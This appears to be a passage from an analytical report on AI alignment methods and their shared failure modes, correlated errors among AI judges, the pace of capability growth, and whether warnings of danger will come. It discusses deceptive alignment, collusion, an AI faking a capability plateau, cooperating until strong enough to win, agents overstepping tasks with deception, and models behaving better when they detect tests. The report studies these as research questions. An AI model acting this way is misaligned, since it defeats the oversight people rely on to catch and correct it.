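The reasoning behind the cells matters more than the marks. Human feedback and weak-to-strong training are both marked in the capability column, but for different reasons. Human feedback is exposed because people can't reward true statements once they can no longer tell which statements are true. Weak-to-strong training relies on each generation of AI to supervise the next, so it could break down if one generation were far ahead of the one before. If AI became superhuman in many small steps, human feedback would fail, but weak-to-strong training might not. Putting both problems in one column makes the two methods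 look more alike than they are.

Representation engineering has two weak points, both concerning dishonesty. Researchers apply it after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that learned to deceive early in training might be able to trick the procedure. And if developers train a model against a measure of its internal dishonesty, it may learn to keep deceiving people without the measure detecting it.

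Scientist AI avoids most of the failure modes because it lacks goals, which Dung and Mai regard as arguably a precondition for deceptive alignment. But they expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company that built one would risk falling behind its competitors.

### The cheap methods fail alike

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest methods to add to current systems, and all three are exposed to the same five conditions: capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation and generalisation. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are also exposed to collusion. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to a common recipe, in which developers train a model first on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and finally on feedback. All three methods work within this recipe and depend on somebody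 being able to judge the model's output. For example, the "evil" personas that other researchers have linked to emergent misalignment come from the first stage, before any of these methods is applied.

According to the International AI Safety Report's 2025 update on technical safeguards, all current techniques for managing AI risk have flaws, but layering them can give much stronger protection. However, if a developer used all three cheap methods, any one of five conditions could defeat all three layers.

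Dung and Mai found that debate and representation engineering make a better combination. Apart from an unresolved question about the cost of debate, the only condition that threatens both is dangerous generalisation. They therefore recommend much more research on adding debate to the standard recipe, which leading companies are well placed to do. They knew of no leading system trained with debate, and it may not be compatible with current practice, because debate and iterated amplification both assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Today's models acquire most of their abilities before alignment training starts.

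They also concluded that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes but carry a high safety tax. Private companies are unlikely to accept this tax, so they suggest well-resourced public research programmes and political action to make developers more willing to accept it. They consider dangerous generalisation one of the field's most pressing research problems because six of the seven methods are exposed to it.

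### How far to trust the table

Every cell in the table is a judgement. Dung and Mai describe the analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain" and offer it to show that such comparisons are possible. The conference version, published in July 2026, nine months after the preprint, has the same marks and contradictions.

The paper's most serious contradiction concerns iterated amplification. In the table, it is not exposed to deception or collusion, but according to the text, AIs working on different sub-tasks may be prone to both. The paper's conclusions draw on both versions. It lists iterated amplification among the methods with the fewest failure modes, which follows from the table, but also states that deception may be a problem for every method except debate and Scientist AI, which follows from the text. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two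 and is no longer among the most promising methods. There is a smaller discrepancy for Scientist AI. Its exposure to extreme capability is unclear in the table, but the text counts extreme capability as a failure mode, partly because a superintelligent chatbot with no goals could still manipulate people or be misused.

The trade-off between cost and number of failure modes is also weaker than supposed. Dung and Mai describe representation engineering as cheap, yet it has just two failure modes in the table, as few as iterated amplification. But a dash in the table means only that a condition doesn't undermine a method, not that the method works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that many researchers assume understanding a model's internals makes it safer, although this is largely untested.

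The case for combining debate with representation engineering depends on how Dung and Mai rate debate on deception, the only failure mode they count against representation engineering but not against debate. They argue that debate, "if successful", can uncover a deceptive system. They make nearly the same concession about weak-to-strong training, where a sufficiently good feedback process might prevent deception, but they still count that method as vulnerable to it. If they treated debate the same way, adding it to representation engineering would cover no further failure mode.

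In the table as printed, representation engineering and Scientist AI, a combination Dung and Mai don't discuss, would make an even better pair, since no condition threatens both. But if nobody is willing to pay for Scientist AI, representation engineering is on its own. Safety tax differs from the other failure modes because a cheap method can't make up for an expensive one that nobody built.

Counting shared failure modes can also exaggerate the overlap between methods. Dung and Mai chose general failure modes, which methods are most likely to share, and left out the specific ones on which methods differ. Two of their columns also overlap, since one of their examples of dangerous generalisation, a system that learns to pretend to be honest during training, is very close to deception. The count can understate the overlap too, because the table doesn't show how likely each condition is. One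 likely shared condition is worse than several unlikely ones, since the chance of joint failure depends mostly on what happens in the worlds where every method does badly.

### Evaluations and governance are missing

Dung and Mai covered only methods that try to make a system safe through its training or design. They recommended monitoring, safety evaluations and governance as further layers because these are so different from the seven methods. But different kinds of work can still share a failure mode. A system that pretends to be aligned during training could presumably do the same in a safety evaluation, and a law that requires expensive precautions meets the same resistance to the safety tax as an expensive training method.

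Later work is broader but doesn't repeat the comparison. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that formal verification, guardrails on running systems and alignment training each leave important failure modes unaddressed. It also points out that a tiny failure rate can produce many failures when people use a system millions of times. Both points support using several layers of protection, but they don't show whether those layers fail in the same circumstances.

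Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, emergency intervention and recovery as barriers, and consider how each could fail. They deliberately don't score how likely or how detectable each failure is, but they warn that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a catastrophe and recovering from it. No published table seems to extend Dung and Mai's analysis of seven methods to the whole field.

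### Whether one AI can check another

The table includes collusion, but one AI system can miss another's mistakes without any cooperation if the two have the same blind spots. This affects AI feedback most directly, but also weak-to-strong training when the supervisor is a model, and debate when an AI replaces the human judge to save money. Researchers can measure how often models make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson did with independently written programs, because there are plenty of models and questions with known answers.

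*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets. Two are public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, with 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM project. The third contains ratings by 20 models of 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. Accurate models agree a lot because they are right, so for the leaderboards the paper measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

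When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On HELM, sharing a company added about two percentage points to the rate of agreement, and a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added more than five. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added nearly seven points, and the same increase in accuracy added just over one. Pairs of accurate models from different companies and with different architectures still had highly correlated errors.

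Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, since all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants didn't suit it.

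Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same tendency with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement is misleading. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

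"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" measures how similar two models' mistakes are. The measure is 0 for two models that agree only as often as their accuracy implies, and higher for models that make the same mistakes. It uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. The paper sorts 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compares each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

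In a test of how similarity affects oversight, nine judge models graded other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, even after adjusting for the model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model gave a small Qwen model 71% and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate.

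Similar mistakes also limited weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with the largest gains where its mistakes differed most from its supervisor's. Part of the improvement came from knowledge that only the weaker model had. If models' mistakes keep converging, stronger models will gain less from weak supervision.

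Forecasting gives the highest correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already resolved. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, where the error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Some answers may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro also removed the 27% of questions on which all three models were correct and extremely confident. The average correlation hardly changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

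These numbers probably overstate how alike the models are. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. If every question is a toss-up and two forecasters give 50% with unrelated random deviations of about ten points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro compares the models with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but took that range from earlier research instead of measuring it on the same questions. The three models were also much less accurate than the combined forecast of Metaculus users.

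### How much depends on the baseline

The same difficulty affects the studies of multiple-choice questions, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed. One of them, Nikhil Garg, also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. They point out that "too much agreement" makes sense only against a baseline, a description of how independent models would behave. Earlier studies had based theirs mainly on accuracy. Jo, Garg and Raghavan added the difficulty of each question, with a standard formula from educational testing:

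P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is a model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Given these values, the baseline treats the models as independent, so any remaining correlation counts as excess.

On the same HELM and Hugging Face data, the excess agreement shrank considerably, and some of the strong positive correlations became slightly negative. Most of the apparent similarity could therefore come from models succeeding on easy questions and failing on hard ones. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so choosing a baseline requires a theory of what independence should look like.

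The result also depends on which models are in the data, because the formula infers a question's difficulty from how many of them get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, because the formula attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. Their similarity became visible as the analysis included more models from other companies. The low figure for HELM could therefore mean that its models are independent, or that they are all so similar that the data can't show it. The Hugging Face data are clearer. The models there fall into two clusters that match who built them and what they were built from, and the researchers conclude that some shared structure is real.

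For oversight, this is mostly a dispute about why models fail together. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, all the excess joint failures come from differences in difficulty. Those failures are just as harmful, because when a question is too hard for both the AI that wrote an answer and the AI that checks it, the mistake still gets through. But the cause affects the remedy. If the models share a quirk of training, a checker trained differently should help. If certain questions are hard for language models in general, a developer needs a checker for which they are easier, such as a human expert or a program that can verify the answer.

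Studies from September 2026 have tried to account for difficulty. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses, as an AI judge does in AI feedback. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote among three such judges would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent, but the actual figure was 93.3%.

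When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, the average correlation between pairs of frontier models hardly changed on that dataset (0.465 before, 0.467 after) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But they measured difficulty by the mistakes of weaker models. A question can be easy for weaker models and hard for stronger ones, or the reverse, so the adjustment may have missed some of what frontier models find hard.

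Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models in pairs, using the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. After accounting for this, the average pair still shared more mistakes than chance would produce, by roughly 14% of the maximum possible excess. This is a much weaker result than a correlation of 0.77, but it suggests that question difficulty doesn't fully explain why models make the same mistakes.

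### Choosing a checker that differs

Using a checker from another company often does little to reduce shared errors. In the data from Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for three versions of Google's Gemini. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to its hypothesis, an auditor from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the system's main judge. On estimation problems, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, and belonging to the same family made no clear difference. By the investor's formula, 30 answers with that correlation count as only 1.65 independent ones.

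Some pairs of models do make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models in its test. Every pair among eight weaker models had a correlation above 0.85, the reverse of the pattern that Goel and colleagues found. The study is small, with 62 questions, but it is a reason to measure error correlations for the models one intends to use instead of relying on a general trend.

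Tieman and Markou tried to predict which pairs of models would differ in their failures by measuring how similar their writing was. They compressed text from both models together, since similar texts compress better as a pair. Pairs whose writing was less alike by this measure shared fewer failures on unrelated tests. The excess in shared failures was about half as large among the least similar fifth of pairs as among the most similar fifth.

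Mixing strong and weak models also adds independence, but it doesn't always produce the most accurate vote. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five much less accurate ones, which doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the six frontier judges alone and 93.3% for the three from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the limits of voting more clearly. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model.

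Even a complete set of pairwise measurements can underestimate how often all methods fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the estimate is imprecise, and a few errors in the answer key would change it noticeably. But Chen also proved that sets of models with the same accuracies and pairwise correlations can differ in how often they all fail together.

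Researchers could apply the same measurements to safety methods. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse dangerous requests, but later research found that the two had similar effects on a model's behaviour. Goel and colleagues suggest that funders compare models after different kinds of safety training to see which research bets really differ. This would replace some of Dung and Mai's judgements with measurements, at least for methods that developers can already apply to a working model.

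## The assumption that AI progress is gradual

Goel and colleagues suggest comparing safety methods on today's models, but this helps with future models only if they are not too different from today's. Most AI safety work depends on some version of this assumption that progress is gradual. "Gradual" can mean that capability rises without leaps, or that it rises slowly enough for people to keep up. Some lines of work need only one of these to be true, while others need both.

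### What Google DeepMind assumes

Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps, which they call "approximate continuity". The assumption holds only as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Their example of a jump is a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. If that happened, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

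The assumption is about how much capability each increase in inputs brings, and it doesn't limit how fast AI advances in calendar time. Shah and colleagues deliberately leave that speed open because automated research could accelerate progress. If ten years' worth of research effort went into a few months and produced ten years' worth of progress, that progress would still be gradual relative to the inputs.

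Assuming gradual progress lets Google DeepMind correct its approach as it goes. It also means that safety methods only have to work on AI that could plausibly arrive in the next few rounds of scaling up, not on arbitrarily powerful AI.

According to *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, an online summary of the plan, the paper's main evidence is that large jumps are rare in fields where people are already optimising hard, and that scores on broad benchmarks tend not to rise suddenly. The paper attributes most reported "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, to how researchers measured them. This is reasonable evidence about the past, but it comes mostly from a period when people did the research, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when AI does most of it.

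### Jumps and steep stretches

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit uses two cliffs to explain the difference between a jump and fast progress. One is a step function, which goes from low to high with nothing in between. The other looks the same from a distance but is a very steep curve that passes through every level in between.

Kulveit applies the distinction to several variables besides speed, including an AI's generality, power and ability to deceive people. If the ability to deceive appeared suddenly, developers would go straight from models that can't fool them to models whose deception they can't detect. If it developed gradually, some models would try to deceive people and do it badly. Developers could experiment on these, so they would probably get more than one attempt at alignment. They could also align a system roughly as capable as themselves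 and use it to help align the next one. Gradual progress also makes warnings more likely, though people would still have to recognise them.

Kulveit finds that people usually expect the same kind of change across the different variables, although someone could expect gradual change in one and a sudden jump in another. He suspects these views come more from habits of mathematical thinking than from observation, which would explain why years of debate have changed few minds.

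One reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI also expect people to be able to draw some smooth curves through AI progress afterwards, but don't expect those curves to track what matters most in practice. Kulveit replied that he expects some curves to jump, mostly ones nobody cares about. Both sides therefore agree that the dispute is about which measures matter, and smooth progress on a benchmark can't settle that.

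How gradual progress looks also depends on the horizontal axis. Kulveit notes that the leap in computer Go from DeepMind's AlphaGo to its AlphaZero looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort instead of dates. Shah and colleagues' assumption is about progress plotted against a measure of this kind rather than dates.

### Who needs smoothness and who needs slowness

Evaluations need smoothness and, usually, slowness. The score that triggers safeguards serves as a warning line some distance below the dangerous level. This fails if a model goes from below the line to above the dangerous level between two tests. The developer also needs time to build the safeguards, and Shah and colleagues propose to prepare them according to forecasts of when models will reach each threshold. If the relevant ability doubles every D months and the safeguards take T months to build, then

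safety margin = 2^(T/D)

is the least factor by which the warning line must lie below the dangerous level. For safeguards that take six months, the factor is 1.9 if ability doubles every six and a half months, 3.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and 64 if it doubles every month. A developer that is willing to stop and wait can manage with a smaller margin, because waiting gives the safeguards time to catch up. But waiting doesn't help if a model has already leapt over the margin.

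Iterative alignment research also depends on gradual progress. Researchers find a flaw in a current model, fix it, and see whether the fix works on the next one. The next model has to be similar enough for the lesson to carry over, and researchers need enough time between models to do the work. Shah and colleagues expect that if progress accelerates, AI will have to take on more of the safety work itself. That would reduce the need for slow progress, but only if people could trust the AI's research.

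Using each model to supervise its successor mainly requires progress to be smooth. Dung and Mai observed that weak-to-strong training becomes risky when one generation is far ahead of the one before. The speed of progress in calendar time matters much less, because the supervisor is also a machine and can work about as fast as the model it supervises. Kulveit adds that iterated amplification, if it worked, should slow down when it reaches a stretch of steep progress, which would alert its developers. Slow progress would still help people check the supervisors, since small errors could build up over many generations.

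AI laws generally depend more on progress being slow than on its being smooth. METR has published a guide for lab staff to the laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in July 2026, and its required annual independent audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If AI's abilities double every 3.6 months, they will grow about 32-fold in the year and a half between those dates, and auditors will face the same gap whether or not the growth is smooth. Smoothness matters for laws that use compute thresholds, since these assume that similar amounts of computation produce similar abilities.

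These lines of work therefore only partly share the assumption that progress is gradual. If progress were smooth but very fast, older models might still be able to supervise newer ones while regulation fell behind. If progress jumped suddenly after several slow years, laws could already be in place, but supervision by older models could be useless.

### What the trend lines show

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The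 time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a similar trend on a separate set of machine-learning tasks. It estimates that time horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months. The increase is fairly steady across the ten models it lists, with no release far from the trend. These trends support the assumption that progress is smooth, but they count against plans that need it to be slow, because METR's doubling time is now little more than half its long-run average.

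The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours, counting the model's attempts to cheat as failures. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range that METR considers reliable. This uncertainty makes jumps hard to identify, because the gap between two models could be several times larger or smaller than it looks.

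Equal proportional increases in time horizon can also require unequal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the time a person needs. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An apparent spurt in progress could partly come from models crossing the range where difficulty barely rises.

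Forecasters have had trouble predicting the pace of AI progress. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already seemed much too low, since Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after a model with a five-hour horizon. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but the two may not be comparable because the tasks are different.

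The best evidence of a break in trend concerns what models can do without writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, researchers estimated that Astra's time horizon on such tasks was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April, that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra may therefore be years ahead of that forecast. The new estimate is rough, however, because Astra solved nearly everything in the test.

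There is also evidence that progress is slower than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so this is a good reason to doubt that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job. It is less reassuring about dangers such as hacking, where an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

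### Jump, steep stretch or pass mark?

The most abrupt recent result comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test used a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which came out about three months later, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it to hold for a lot longer. The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

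A pass-or-fail test of a long attack can turn a small improvement into a jump from no successes to all successes, which looks like Kulveit's step function. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, all of which must work. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it in about 3% of runs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it in about 72%.

AISI's previous flagship test, The Last Ones, had 32 steps, and the institute counted partial progress as well as complete attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps (69%) on average, compared with 16 (50%) for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The lead looks smaller when measured by steps than by complete attacks, since Opus 4.6 completed none.

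The pass mark doesn't explain everything, though. The security company Irregular ran many separate challenges, which measure progress in finer steps. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on one set of challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at medium, and from 17% to 39% at hard. Neither model solved any elite challenges. On a second test, of complete attack scenarios, the average rose from 27% to 59%. These are large gains for one release, but GPT-6 Astra was still well short of solving everything.

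Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the previous release only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. AISI keeps having to revise its trend for the length of cyber tasks AI can handle. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the February trend.

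Two companies' models reached a similar level in cyber attack tests, which counts against a single lucky breakthrough. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvement in areas such as programming and working independently.

Most likely, cyber capability rose steeply for a while, and the pass mark made the rise look like a sudden jump. None of these scores can show whether Shah and colleagues' assumption held, because that depends on how much more computing power and research went into GPT-6 Astra than into its predecessor. The distinction between a steep rise and a jump matters less to people who build evaluations. Their hardest test went from impossible to solved within one generation of models, so its pass rate could not show how close the danger was. The time and cost of each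 success are more informative. Constantin gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so performance was still improving after the pass rate had reached its ceiling.

### Smooth but too fast

One commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* asked whether a smooth rise from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours would differ in practice from a jump. The commenter didn't consider this realistic, but thought that even two years would probably be wasted, because the safety problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause. Another reader suggested that smoothness stops helping once AI changes faster than its overseers can complete an "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

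Capability can reach that point without a sudden jump. Suppose that AI speeds up AI research so much that each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the next takes 1.8 and the one after that 0.9, so any number of doublings would fit within 7.2 months. In practice some limit, such as the supply of chips, would stop this, but nobody knows how soon.

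METR looked for signs of such acceleration inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR thought that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A single doubling of speed is also far from the runaway case, which requires the acceleration to continue.

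Kulveit gave the commenter two answers. First, an AI able to improve that much in a day would probably not appear in a world like today's, because other systems that learn very fast would have come before it. Second, developers control the training, so if capability rises continuously, they can notice the rise getting steeper and slow down or stop, which they cannot do halfway through a jump. This requires fast oversight, which Kulveit thought developers might have in place because an earlier, smaller disaster had taught them to be careful.

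OpenAI's August warning about Astra, issued before the model's release, supports the claim that developers can notice rapid progress coming. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack, so it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls. A model at that threshold can, for instance, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it did rate as Critical. The company had time to respond, but it did so by strengthening safeguards and then releasing the model, which is little evidence about whether companies would stop training with rivals close behind.

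Another commenter suggested that a misaligned AI might have the incentive and ability to fake a plateau at about human level, then go on improving until it was much stronger without developers noticing. A developer could guard against this by pausing after fixed amounts of training computation, regardless of test results. But it would have to choose the stopping points before knowing where the danger begins, and during each pause it would learn only what its other methods could detect.

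## The assumption that danger will give recognisable warnings

Gradual progress makes it more likely that a dangerous ability or tendency will first appear in a weak form, but that protects people only if they recognise it. A warning has to get through five steps:

1. Something happens that reveals the danger.
2. Somebody notices.
3. They understand that it is dangerous.
4. They trace it to its cause.
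5. Someone with the power to respond believes them and acts in time.

A warning leads to a response only if all five of these steps work. If each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 33% of warnings lead to a response, and making one step perfect raises this to just 41%. Repeated warnings help, since only one has to get through. Three independent warnings would produce a response 70% of the time. But they may all fail at the same step, for instance because the staff who receive alarms have no clear rule for stopping an experiment.

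### Which steps each line of work needs

| Line of work | Steps it supplies | What it needs from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations | Noticing, because testers go looking for danger | Models that behave in tests as they do in real use, and someone who acts on the results |
| Interpretability | Noticing and tracing, possibly before a model has done anything wrong | Dangerous tendencies that researchers can read inside the model, and someone who acts |
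| Company thresholds | Understanding and action, which the company settles in advance | Tests that reveal the ability before it does harm, and a threshold too clear to dispute |
| Incident-reporting laws | A route from the company that notices to the officials who can act | A company that notices the incident and accepts that the law covers it |
| Agreements after a shocking event | Action across borders | All four earlier steps, with several governments accepting the same account of the cause |

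The plan in the last row depends most on a warning. Many people in AI policy expect governments to refuse strong measures until something frightening happens and then become willing, so the plan relies almost entirely on that event.

Interpretability depends least on the first step, because researchers could in principle find a bad tendency before a model acts on it, while the other four all need a visible sign.

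### The argument that no warning will come

Early writers on AI risk, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave a reason to expect no warning before a catastrophe. A misaligned system clever enough to be a threat would realise that developers would retrain it or shut it down if it misbehaved while still weak, so it would cooperate until it was strong enough to win. People would therefore have to do all the safety work in advance.

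This argument looks weaker than it did. Developers now retrain and replace models every few months, so a model that expects to lose its goals in the next round of training has little reason to wait and might make a clumsy early attempt. A model confident that its successors will share its goals still has a reason to wait, though. Abilities are also uneven, so a model could be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether it will be caught.

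Early warning signs have appeared. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and used some deception. These cases refute the strongest version of the old argument, at least for current systems. But the catalogue can only include agents that somebody caught, so it gives little indication of how many hid successfully.

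### Models that recognise tests

A model can prevent a warning from appearing without having a long-term plan. It only has to behave better when it thinks it is being tested, and current models are fairly good at telling when they are.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat the same company's older ones. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, though its weakest model was also its smallest. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026, so later models can probably do better.

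The ranking based on these scores depends on the mix of transcripts, because every model tested rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from what a company's customers send. More importantly, Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the possibility otherwise.

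*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, checked whether models suspected they were being tested without being prompted to. In dangerous tasks where their reasoning was visible, models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and in 6% of episodes in which they kept acting and seeing the results. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others.

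If suspicion caused the whole difference, testing such a model would understate its unsafe rate. With a true rate of 39%, testers would measure 36% if the model suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, which is a minor error, but about 25% if it suspected a test in 90% of them. So this bias could be small today and serious in a few years. But suspicion may not be the cause, since the danger may also be easiest to see in the most artificial scenarios. In one episode the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, and then carried out the dangerous instruction.

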